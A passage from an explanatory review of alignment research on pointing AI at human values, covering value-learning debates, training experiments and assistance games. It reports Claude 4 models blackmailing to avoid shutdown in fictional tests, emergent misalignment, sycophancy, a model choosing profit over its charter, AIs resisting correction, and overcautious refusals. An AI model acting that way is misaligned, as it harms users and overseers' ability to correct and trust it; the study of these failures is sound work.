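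To show that MIRI had considered value identification hard, Barnett quoted a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". He also cited a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods a room because its goal of filling a cauldron leaves out everything else Mickey Mouse cares about. In Barnett's view, the complexity of human values means that an AI has to learn them, but it is little evidence of how hard alignment is once an AI can learn them.

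### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He said, as in his note on the wishes essay, that the complexity of values matters for what an AI has to want. In his view, giving an AI any chosen preference is already unreliable, and it becomes harder and more dangerous when the preference is complicated.

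One participant summarized Barnett's view as being that designers now need to give the AI only a very short message, since they could tell it to call GPT and ask what's good. Barnett called this reasonably accurate. Bensinger answered that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up is also short, but doesn't solve any part of alignment. Others thought this was a poor analogy because a stranger on the phone would lack context and think more slowly than the AI, whereas a language model inside the system could share its whole train of thought.

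That would let the language model judge plans with more information, but its judgment might still fail when the AI searches for the plans the model rates highest. Soares similarly said that the hard part is "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", rather than knowing to call an ambulance for a woman in labour whose car has a flat tyre. He thinks ordinary people can't directly single out such concepts either.

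Barnett considered this standard unreasonable. Yudkowsky's essay on wishes refers to the judgments "you would make", which suggests an ordinary human standard. That is a fair reading of the essay, but Barnett also defined value identification as specifying a function that an AI can optimize safely, which requires more than ordinary human judgment. The owner has ordinary human judgment, and she might approve the plan that pays for smiles if the AI described it as a revised bonus structure. A language model that judged as she does would make the same mistake if given the same description.

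A MIRI researcher acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to handle language so well so early. Yudkowsky called the central role of language models a small reason for optimism, but thought the opacity of deep learning far outweighed it. He would also rather give an AI goals such as accepting correction or having little impact on the world, and thought the training text lacked these goals because people don't have such values. A critic replied that people still write about them.

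### Following a pointer through a model

Soares called indirection, or pointing at values instead of specifying them, probably the right high-level answer to the difficulty of describing goodness to a computer, and said that value learning is not very hard if indirection works. But he worries that "whatever people would find worth pursuing after careful thought" could refer either to what people would actually conclude or to what they would conclude according to a language model's understanding of them. He thinks the two could lead to vastly different outcomes, because small flaws in the model's account of how people reason about philosophy could compound.

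Suppose a model predicts each step in Margaret's thinking correctly 98% of the time, and she takes 50 steps, each building on the last. If errors are independent, the chance that the model predicts all 50 steps correctly is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. People do revisit their conclusions, which would correct some errors, and different steps may lead to the same conclusion. But a model that matches Margaret's answers to 98% of single questions could still be a poor substitute for her when she thinks something through.

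Barnett asked Soares to predict something humans could do that upcoming models could not. Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1991 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect it to come up with an idea like CEV. He added that this only loosely tested the ability in question, because an AI might see the need for indirection and still be a bad thing to point at.

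### Whether good behaviour shows what a model cares about

In 2023 Barnett had set aside the question of what models care about, but he argued about it directly in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). The paper responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that present training methods produce AIs with alien motives. Barnett and his co-authors point out that millions of people use AIs every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch them plotting to kill everyone. A colleague who brings in home-made cookies could be planning to poison the office, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

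The essay *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* goes further, arguing that AIs are basically coming to do what people intend, because they have stayed "really nice and somewhat naive" even as developers applied more and more reinforcement learning.

Yudkowsky and Soares replied to this kind of evidence in the online supplement to their book. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* gives the example of ChatGPT, which will say that encouraging a psychotic person's delusions is harmful but then encourage them in a long conversation. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as early evidence that an AI can know what friendliness is without acting on it. But they acknowledge that the model may in some sense forget what it knows after hours of conversation, which would be a failure of memory rather than motivation.

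Another page of the supplement, *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, considers evidence that language models contain something like a general direction for goodness. Yudkowsky and Soares call this minor good news, but they doubt that the direction corresponds to real goodness. It might, for example, give too much weight to social consensus. They mention that Llama 2 refused to explain how to gut a fish on the grounds that this was unethical. They add that even if a model's concept of goodness were right, nobody knows how to make an AI pursue only that concept and keep doing so as it becomes smarter.

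Barnett and colleagues answer that the harmful behaviours in the supplement are rare and recognizably human. This is evidence against the claim that the motives are alien, but weaker evidence that they are good, because an AI that cares about people and one that seeks its raters' approval would both behave well in most conversations. The cookie analogy also relies on long experience with colleagues, and nobody has comparable experience with AIs more capable than people.

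Joe Carlsmith agrees in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI can understand a concept without being motivated by it. But language models learn what "helpfulness" and "honesty" mean very early, from a vast amount of human text, and he thinks this makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives. If so, the order in which an AI learns things matters, as Turner argued against Demski.

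In the 2023 discussion, Vojta Kovařík granted that language models already care about people's preferences, but said the problem was to make powerful AIs care about them robustly. To make the disagreement more concrete, he said that one thing that would change his mind is a model that nobody could jailbreak, or trick into breaking its rules, even without filters on its inputs or outputs. Barnett and colleagues give jailbreaks little weight, because they see no reason to expect that a superintelligent AI's surroundings will select its inputs to deceive it. However, when a learned concept is used to score plans, the search for the highest-scoring plan selects the inputs, and it will favour any plan wrongly scored as excellent. Their argument may still hold for an AI that answers questions.

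## Experiments on training language models toward named values

Developers of language models already make modest use of learned concepts. They give a model the name of a value, such as honesty, or some examples of it, and rely on the model's own concept for cases that the name and examples don't cover. Experiments on this practice rarely involve a search for the highest-scoring plan, so they provide little evidence about whether a concept would remain reliable under such a search. They do show what the training taught, which is often not quite what the developers intended.

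### A single principle

In 2023 Anthropic tested how little a developer needs to write down to train a model toward chosen values. Its method, Constitutional AI, trains one model on another's judgments. The judging model reads a question, two possible answers and a written principle, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. A preference model learns to score answers from many of these choices, and reinforcement learning then trains an assistant to give answers that score highly.

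In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained one preference model on rules against five traits in an AI: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, a tendency to seek risk, and insistence on having its own identity. They trained another on the single principle of doing what is best for humanity, phrased in nine ways.

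At 175 billion parameters, the general version recognized most of the traits nearly as well as the specific one. It also recognized ordinary harmful answers better than a preference model trained on human feedback, although its own training had not targeted them. It did badly on identity, where it preferred the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less connected to the good of humanity. The general principle worked only at the largest size, and the 52-billion-parameter version was much worse at recognizing the traits.

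The assistants trained on the general principle also behaved in ways that nobody had specified. One was asked whether it would say that a country should welcome immigrants, and it replied that an AI should leave such opinions to people, though none of the nine phrasings of the principle mentions politics. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns that a model interprets a phrase like "good for humanity" using its training data, so it may favour the perspectives best represented there, and that this bias is hard to see before people start using the model. Kundu and colleagues also consider it a drawback that a short constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque model.

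The experiment also gave the model more help than the phrase "a single principle" suggests. In one of the nine phrasings, the question is which answer puts humanity's good ahead of the AI's own interests, which nearly names the traits being tested. The evaluations covered models' statements about power and survival, not their actions.

### Narrow lessons and broad traits

Developers can also teach a value through examples without naming it. The model then has to infer what the examples have in common, and it may settle on something much broader than the developers expected. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a case first reported in 2025. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and none mentioned it. As expected, the trained model wrote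 insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. For example, it told a user who was fed up with their husband to consider a hitman. With GPT-4.1, the rate of harmful or hostile answers was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

In control experiments, training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Because the insecure code was identical whether or not the user had asked for it, Betley and colleagues conclude that the model responds to the assistant's apparent intent. A malicious assistant would secretly give people dangerous code, so the examples without such a request fit "be malicious" as well as they fit "write insecure code".

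The model became only partly malicious. Most of its answers to the unrelated questions were still harmless, and it usually still refused openly harmful requests. It gave bad answers more often when the question asked for a reply formatted as code, which suggests that the new trait was still partly tied to the context of the training examples.

Training a model toward a good trait can have side effects too. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote language models' replies in real conversations with people to sound warmer, while aiming to keep the content the same. They trained five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and then asked them factual questions. The error rate rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. It rose by 8.6 points on medical questions and by 5.4 on a test of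 whether models promote conspiracy theories and other disinformation.

When users stated a false belief along with the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The warm models also did worse when users expressed sadness. In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathizes and agrees. In the care home, such a model might agree with an unhappy resident who has decided she no longer needs her heart tablets.

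Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the warm models' extra errors. A general loss of capability is unlikely, because the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but controlling for length only reduced the increase in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0. Three models trained on the same conversations in a cold, direct style ranged from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. This makes it unlikely that retraining on these conversations in any style would have done the same damage, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth.

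The proposed cause is that people who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting each other, so the two habits occur together in the text models learn from. If so, the models learned warmth fairly accurately as people practise it, but the developers wanted only warmth that doesn't make the models less truthful.

### Sixty-six values from one constitution

Each of these studies looks for the side effects of a single lesson. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured such effects across a set of values and asked whether they were predictable before training.

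They started from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how its Claude models should behave, which other researchers had broken down into 211 statements. They kept statements that describe a single trait, that a reader could recognize in one exchange, and whose opposite a model would demonstrate. The last criterion excluded values such as not posing an existential threat to humanity, because models refused to produce the opposite behaviour. After removing duplicates, they had 66 values, including giving honest feedback on creative work when false praise is tempting and respecting the user's chosen approach after voicing concerns.

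The experiment used four base models, two from the Olmo family and two from Qwen, with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues trained separate copies of each model on one value at a time, in two ways:

- In *preference tuning*, the model sees pairs of answers and learns to favour the one that better serves the value. Public datasets contained enough relevant pairs for 49 of the values, at 4,000 pairs each.
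- In *supervised tuning*, the model learns to imitate answers that serve the value. Another language model wrote 5,000 examples for each.

To test the results, they used 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions, and had a language model judge how well each reply served a given value. Averaging over the scenarios that involve a value gives the model an adherence score for it between 0 and 1. The effect of training is then

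shift = (after − before) / (1 − before) if adherence rises

shift = (after − before) / before if adherence falls.

Suppose a model scores 0.60 on honest feedback. If training it to respect users' choices raises the score to 0.70, the model has closed a quarter of the gap to perfect adherence, and the shift is 0.25. If the score drops to 0.45, the model has lost a quarter of the adherence it had, and the shift is −0.25. Each combination of model and method has its own table of shifts, with a row for each of the 49 trained values and a column for each of the 66 tested values.

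Training moved models toward the chosen value by 0.26 to 0.42 on average, depending on the combination, but it also shifted other values. In the smaller Qwen model after preference tuning, the average shift was 0.33 for the trained value and 0.18, up or down, for the rest. In the worst case, training on one value reduced the model's adherence to another by 79%.

### Predicting the side effects

A developer who wants to know what else will change when a model is trained toward a value might start by reading the value's description. Liu and colleagues tested an automated version of this. They used a standard tool that turns sentences into lists of numbers, with similar lists for sentences with similar meanings, and measured how similar the descriptions of each pair of values were.

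They also measured how similar the values were inside the models. To represent a value, they had a model give answers that served it and answers that opposed it, averaged the model's internal activity over each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, called a persona vector, is a direction in the model's internal activity. Two values are similar if their vectors point in nearly the same direction. A related method estimates the direction in which training on such answers would push the activity.

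They then ranked all the pairs of values by similarity and by the size of the shift, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the order is identical and 0 means there is no relationship. The correlation was 0.05 when similarity was measured by comparing descriptions of the values, and 0.45 for the best measures based on internal activity.

No measure of similarity could have reached a correlation of 1, because similarity is mutual and training effects need not be. For example, training on honesty might make a model more cautious even if training on caution doesn't make it more honest. Liu and colleagues estimate the highest possible correlation at about 0.89. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, so descriptions account for less than 1%, internal activity for about 20%, and a perfect measure of similarity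 would account for about 79%.

The tool only partly explains why descriptions predicted poorly. When Liu and colleagues gave the same tool example answers to compare, its predictions improved substantially, although they remained worse than those from internal activity. The written definition of a value apparently leaves out much of what acting on it involves. The definition of warmth, for instance, doesn't mention agreeing that the Earth is flat.

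Still, the descriptions were only about 10 to 25 words each, and the study used a fairly simple tool to compare them. A thoughtful person, or a strong language model given the full constitution, might predict the shifts better. Even the better measures leave most of the variation unexplained, so a developer could use them to decide which side effects to test for first, but would still need to run the tests.

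Liu and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen model on 64 different sets of six values. They then inserted a reply that violated the trained values into a conversation, as if the model had written it, and had the user ask to hear more. Models trained on sets of values with similar persona vectors were better at returning to their values, with a correlation of 0.43. How similar the values' descriptions were had no significant relationship with this ability. The models showed some resistance to a misleading conversation, but a single planted reply is a much weaker challenge than a planner that searches thousands of options for one the model misjudges.

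### Whether models share these values

Different models seem to organize values in similar ways. If the persona vectors for two values were close together in one model, they tended to be close in the others, with an average correlation of 0.84. Liu and colleagues call this preliminary evidence for a shared space of values.

The similarity among the four models' vectors resembles the convergence found in comparisons of whole networks, and it has similar alternative explanations. All four models learned from large amounts of human writing, much of it probably the same. They also produced their contrasting answers under the same instructions, which another model, Gemini, had written for each value. Sharing instructions could make the vectors more alike than the underlying concepts are.

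The agreement also weakens when values are sorted into groups. Liu and colleagues sorted 266 values from real conversations into four groups, covering care for the user, rigorous work, the welfare of society, and integrity, then repeated the sorting with a different model. The two models' similarity patterns correlated at 0.82, but their groupings matched only moderately better than chance, scoring 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical.

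The shifts depended heavily on the training. The tables of shifts correlated at 0.87 to 0.94 between two models that went through the same kind of tuning, but at only 0.60 to 0.69 when a single model went through both kinds. The two kinds of tuning used different examples as well as different methods, so either could explain the difference. Either way, the name of the value and the model's concept of it did not settle what the model would learn. The reference rule, which determines what the name picks out, includes the examples and the way the model learns from them.

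### Teaching the reasons

If examples alone are too ambiguous, developers can add an explanation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried this after Claude 4 models had sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests. The tests gave the AI a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as threatening to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid a shutdown.

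Claude Sonnet 4 was trained on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI behaves well in situations similar to those in tests for blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. This reduced its average rate of bad behaviour on the tests from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the AI also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these, with 85 million tokens (pieces of text, mostly words or parts of words), reduced it to about 1%.

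Training on a very different dataset achieved the same result with 3 million tokens. In this dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, so the AI never faces the dilemma itself. The model trained on this data also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. Most of the improvement came from the quality of the answers. When the researchers skipped the last step of preparing the data, in which Claude rewrites each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate rose back to 19%.

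Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, few of which resembled the tests. This lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, though that training used environments that reward harmlessness, which would not have counteracted the benefit.

This is good evidence that a principle can carry over to situations that weren't in the training, but weaker evidence about which principle the models learned. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of the tests when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. After the constitution training, models' answers about what Claude believes also differed somewhat from their answers about what they themselves believe, and the gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. Part of what they had learned was a description of a character, which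 a model can know without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

### When a few examples point the other way

Training on documents before the usual training on conversations is called midtraining. One version, model-spec midtraining, uses documents about a model following its specification, in the hope that later training on examples of one rule will lead the model to follow the others too. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable such effects are.

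They invented a world in which an AI assigns ships to trade routes. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter with seven clauses, and another described dispatchers who maximize profit. After reading one set or the other, each model learned the job from 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit recommend the same ship. The researchers then tested the model on cases where the two conflict. They also repeated the experiment after replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that clearly favoured the rival motive. These are the results for GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model they used:

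| Documents describe | Measured choice | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour the rival motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the charter | Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Maximizing profit | Profit | 92% | 46% |

When the examples were ambiguous, the documents determined which motive the model learned from them, as their designers had hoped. But 164 examples that fit only one motive then outweighed 190 million tokens of midtraining. The model's conclusion was sensible in a way, since the other 8,028 examples fit both motives and none fit only the other motive. A few predictable mistakes in the care-home manager's ratings had the same effect on the hypothetical system that learned from them.

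Ordinary conversation did not reveal the change. The model that now mostly chose profit still knew the charter, and it said it preferred following rules to making money about as often as the model that followed the charter.

In another test, every example clearly favoured the charter, but the examples demonstrated only five of its seven clauses. After midtraining on unrelated text, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses 19% of the time. Midtraining on the whole charter raised this to 53%, but a smaller model improved only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when Baines and colleagues removed demonstrations of those two clauses from the midtraining documents, leaving only descriptions. This weakens the hope that a written account of good behaviour could cover situations that nobody can demonstrate.

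The charter is fictional, so it was not in any model's training data before midtraining. Honesty and kindness appear throughout human writing, so a few contrary examples might have less effect on them. But profit is also a familiar idea, and the profit-trained model still changed its behaviour. Baines and colleagues note that AI companies may use better methods than the public ones tested in the study. Their results are compatible with Anthropic's, since they found that midtraining helps when the later training is consistent with it.

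They then replaced the supervised examples with reinforcement learning on ambiguous cases, using another model. Midtraining had increased charter-following by 34% with supervised examples, but only by 8% with reinforcement learning. When the model could reason before answering, it often used the charter to narrow its options, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the most profitable ship anyway.

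## Pointing at people: inferring what they want from what they do

Some proposals point an AI at particular people instead of at a model's concept of a value. An AI whose objective is "what Margaret wants" has to infer what she wants from what she does and says.

### From watching to helping

The basic method is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with a person's behaviour and searches for the reward function behind it, assuming the person acts more or less optimally. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns reward. If Margaret walks past two empty tables every evening to join the card players, a reward function that values company explains this better than one that values sitting down quickly.

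*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two flaws in building a robot that watches someone, learns their reward function and adopts it. First, a robot that watched someone get coffee every morning would want coffee for itself. Designers can fix this by giving the robot the permanent aim of earning reward for the person, so it makes them coffee instead. Second, the method assumes people behave as they would if no robot were there. But someone who wants a robot to make coffee will explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is, and the robot should be able to ask questions.

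Their alternative is a game, which researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world, and after each step both receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).

Here, s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for what the person cares about. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as the person acts. The objective is a pointer because it refers to θ without specifying its value, which depends on the person. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, later argued that such games could be the core of a solution to controlling superintelligent AI.

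Teaching can be the best strategy in this game even though nobody rewards it directly. In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot starts out treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A person who ignored their effect on the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would infer that θ is above 0.5 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each, they lose 0.04, but a robot that takes this as a sign that θ is near 0.5 makes 50 of each, worth 50.

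### Why uncertainty gives a reason to accept correction

Most objectives give a capable system a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve them once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that uncertainty about a person's wishes can reverse this. In its model, a robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to press the switch.

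Suppose the care-home AI is considering moving Margaret to a quieter room. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the move is worth 10 points to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10.

Act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Switch off: 0

Wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because Margaret will stop the move only if it is bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives when the person is rational, and that it is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The result depends on the robot treating a press of the switch as evidence about whether the action is good. If it regarded a press as a random event, it would have no reason to wait.

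An AI assistant can use a similar calculation to decide when to ask a question. Suppose a resident asks for "the usual", and the AI thinks this means tea with 70% probability and coffee with 30%. The right drink is worth 10 points, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking subtracts 1 point for the resident's effort. Asking is worth 9 points and guessing tea is worth 7, so the AI should ask. But if she can exchange a wrong drink for the right one and lose only 2 points, guessing tea is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, and the AI should bring tea without asking.

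*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to assistants built on language models. Its method, REVOIR, lists possible meanings of a request, simulates the answers a user might give to a question, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On a benchmark of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences with about a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask for clarification, which satisfied 44%. When users could correct answers afterwards, REVOIR often calculated that asking first had no benefit. Ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased. Another language model played the users in these tests.

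### Assistance games at scale

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, because the robot has to plan for every goal the person might have. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation exponentially and relaxed the assumption that the person is rational. Studies still used fewer than 20 possible goals until *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) solved a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰.

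The game takes place in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. The human player sees a blueprint of a house, while the assistant sees only the player's actions. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most guesses about an unknown house are wrong and lose points. AssistanceZero learns to predict the house and the player's next actions, then uses these predictions to plan.

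With a simulated player, the AssistanceZero assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built only 3%. Real players rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. Players were impressed by how the AssistanceZero assistant learned from corrections, removing similar blocks after a player removed one or two wrong ones.

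Laidlaw and colleagues needed a realistic model of the player to train the assistant, so they compared eight. Models that simply maximized reward completed about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real players completed 25%. Models that copied recorded players predicted individual actions well but completed only about 9%. The best models combined copying with planning and completed about 26%.

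*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for games that repeat over many rounds. In the long run, the person and the assistant together earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problem that most researchers believe are different are actually the same. The guarantee assumes that the person also follows a prescribed algorithm and that the assistant sees the reward after every round.

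These results show that assistance games no longer have to be toy problems, but they relied on explicit descriptions of the goals, and nobody has such a description of what Margaret wants. In Minecraft, the training rewards came from the blueprint. Laidlaw and colleagues could also learn how players pursue a goal because they knew which house each player was trying to build. An AI that observes Margaret has to infer both what she wants and how her wants lead to her actions.

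### Many explanations for the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this double inference. They represent a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a choice for every situation. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. The person's behaviour is

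π = p(R).

They assume the AI already knows π completely, so it can predict what the person would do in any situation and has nothing left to learn by watching. Even then, every possible reward function fits, because some planner turns it into exactly that behaviour. This is a "no free lunch" result, meaning no method of inference can succeed without assumptions. Whatever policy the AI follows, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

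Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and find that these absurd explanations of Margaret are about as simple as any can be:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does in each situation, and she always succeeds.
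- She wants to avoid exactly what she does in each situation, and she always fails.

Any explanation has to reproduce her behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Each explanation on the list adds only a few lines to this description, but one that most people would accept has to add more. For example, in experiments, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of someone's wants would have to include how far such biases shift each choice.

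Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are simple, provided that the programming language is reasonable. They argue informally that the sensible explanation is longer, and call this a conjecture. They also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem.

### Tea, or coffee chosen backwards

Another result does not depend on the conjecture. Reversing both parts of any explanation (p, R) gives a second explanation that predicts the same behaviour, with a program that is hardly any longer. In the second explanation, the person wants the opposite but plans as if those wants were reversed, so the two reversals cancel out.

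Suppose the home offers Margaret tea or coffee at breakfast, and she picks tea on 98% of days. According to one explanation, she wants tea and chooses well, apart from occasional slips. According to the other, she wants coffee and chooses backwards, apart from occasional slips. If the AI starts with even odds, then

odds after a day with tea = 1 × (0.98 / 0.98) = 1

odds after a day with coffee = 1 × (0.02 / 0.02) = 1.

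After ten years of breakfasts, the odds are still even. Asking her does not help, because speaking is behaviour too, and someone who does everything backwards will say "tea" when she wants coffee.

If the right drink is worth 1 point and the wrong one −1, the AI expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 from serving either drink, so even with ten years of data it has no reason to prefer tea. It also loses its reason to respect the off switch, because pressing it means "stop" under one explanation and "carry on" under the other.

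Alex Turner rejects the second explanation because he thinks goals and rationality aren't fully separate in people. In shard theory, an influence that reliably leads someone to choose tea is a tea shard, and the person has no separate, hidden desire for coffee. This may well be right about people, but it is a claim about how minds work, and an AI could not have derived it from a record of what someone has for breakfast.

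Behaviour also doesn't show what people want in matters they can't affect, such as the happiness of strangers they will never meet. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* proposes inferring some values from others. This might fill such gaps, but only if the AI has interpreted the first set correctly, so it can't settle whether Margaret wants tea.

### What people assume about one another

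Yet people often work out what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and they suggest building some into the machine. They leave open which minimal set would be enough. Their paper and the research it discusses suggest several candidates:

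- *People mostly act toward what they want.* They make mistakes, but less often when more is at stake. Researchers call this noisy rationality.
- *Many mistakes follow known patterns.* People plan only a few steps ahead, forget things, hold false beliefs and give too much weight to immediate rewards.
- *Some wants are more plausible than others.* A wish for tea is more likely than a wish to do, at every moment, exactly what one happens to be doing.
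- *Behaviour under coercion or manipulation does not reveal a new want.* Someone who craves a drug after a forced injection has not shown that they valued it all along.

Assuming that Margaret is noisily rational is enough for the AI to work out whether she wants tea. If the designers start the AI with odds of 99 to 1 that she doesn't choose backwards, the odds stay at 99 to 1 however many breakfasts it observes, because the data provide no evidence either way. These assumptions about how she chooses are part of the pointer's reference rule, since they determine which wants the AI will infer from her behaviour.

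An assumption about how people plan can also mislead the AI. Suppose Margaret has a weak right arm and takes whichever cup is on her left, where the carer always puts the tea. A system that assumes noisy rationality will become steadily more confident that she likes tea. Designers could let the AI start from noisy rationality and revise its model of her planning. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an early attempt at this promising, but the more freely the model can change, the more explanations fit her behavior.

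People do not fully agree on the assumptions either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and another in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. So the designers would also have to choose whose assumptions to use.

Another option is to examine how a person's brain makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and calls his bet. She may want his money and think she has the better cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think from his confidence that he will win. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. If we could read the algorithm she uses, we might see that it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good. But we would have to know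 which part of the algorithm represents her chance of winning, and nothing in her brain labels it.

### Which person, and at which time

Margaret's wants change, and the AI can influence how, so "what Margaret wants" also leaves open which Margaret the AI should serve. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows that an AI that is still learning its values may have a reason to avoid an answer about what they should be. In one example, an AI gives even odds that the right thing is baking cakes or causing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it expects its programmers to say "cake" if it asks them.

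Ask: 1 × 1 = 1 (one cake, which would then be certainly right)

Don't ask: 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 (three deaths, which have an even chance of being right)

The AI doesn't ask. Its design is at fault, because it lets Margaret's answer change which values count as right. Armstrong's remedy is to require that, whatever other facts the AI knows, none of its actions can predictably raise or lower the probability that given values are right. A basic assistance game avoids the problem by fixing θ, which represents what Margaret wants, before play starts, so her answer reveals θ without changing it.

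People's wishes change, so the designers have to choose which moment's wishes the AI should serve. One of the two options Demski describes is an AI that serves people only as they are at the moment. It has no reason to manipulate their later wishes, but it is as inconsistent as they are. Suppose Margaret quarrels with her daughter on Monday and wants the daughter's visits cancelled, but wants them back by Thursday. On her own, she might complain for three days and do nothing, but an efficient AI would tell her daughter on Monday that the visits were cancelled.

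The other option is to serve the person as they were when the AI was switched on. This keeps the target fixed, but the AI may resist later correction. If Margaret was set on a strict diet that day, the AI may keep refusing her cake two years later, and may stop her from switching it off. Demski notes that an AI that correctly inferred what she wanted would do this only if the earlier Margaret would have approved, though the later Margaret may still object.

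Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let preferences change from round to round, but their guarantee requires the whole sequence to be fixed before play begins. They prove fundamental limits on learning to help someone whose preferences can depend on what happened in earlier rounds. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that this kind of dependence is normal, because AI systems influence the values by which people later judge them. An AI that arranges Margaret's evenings for a year will affect how much she likes company.

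The basic game has one person and one θ, but the home has forty residents, along with relatives and staff, so it is also unclear whose wants count. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the person in the off-switch game could stand for the whole human race. But a group may not behave as if it were maximizing a single reward function, so somebody has to decide how to combine its members' wishes.

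### When the machine has learned all it can

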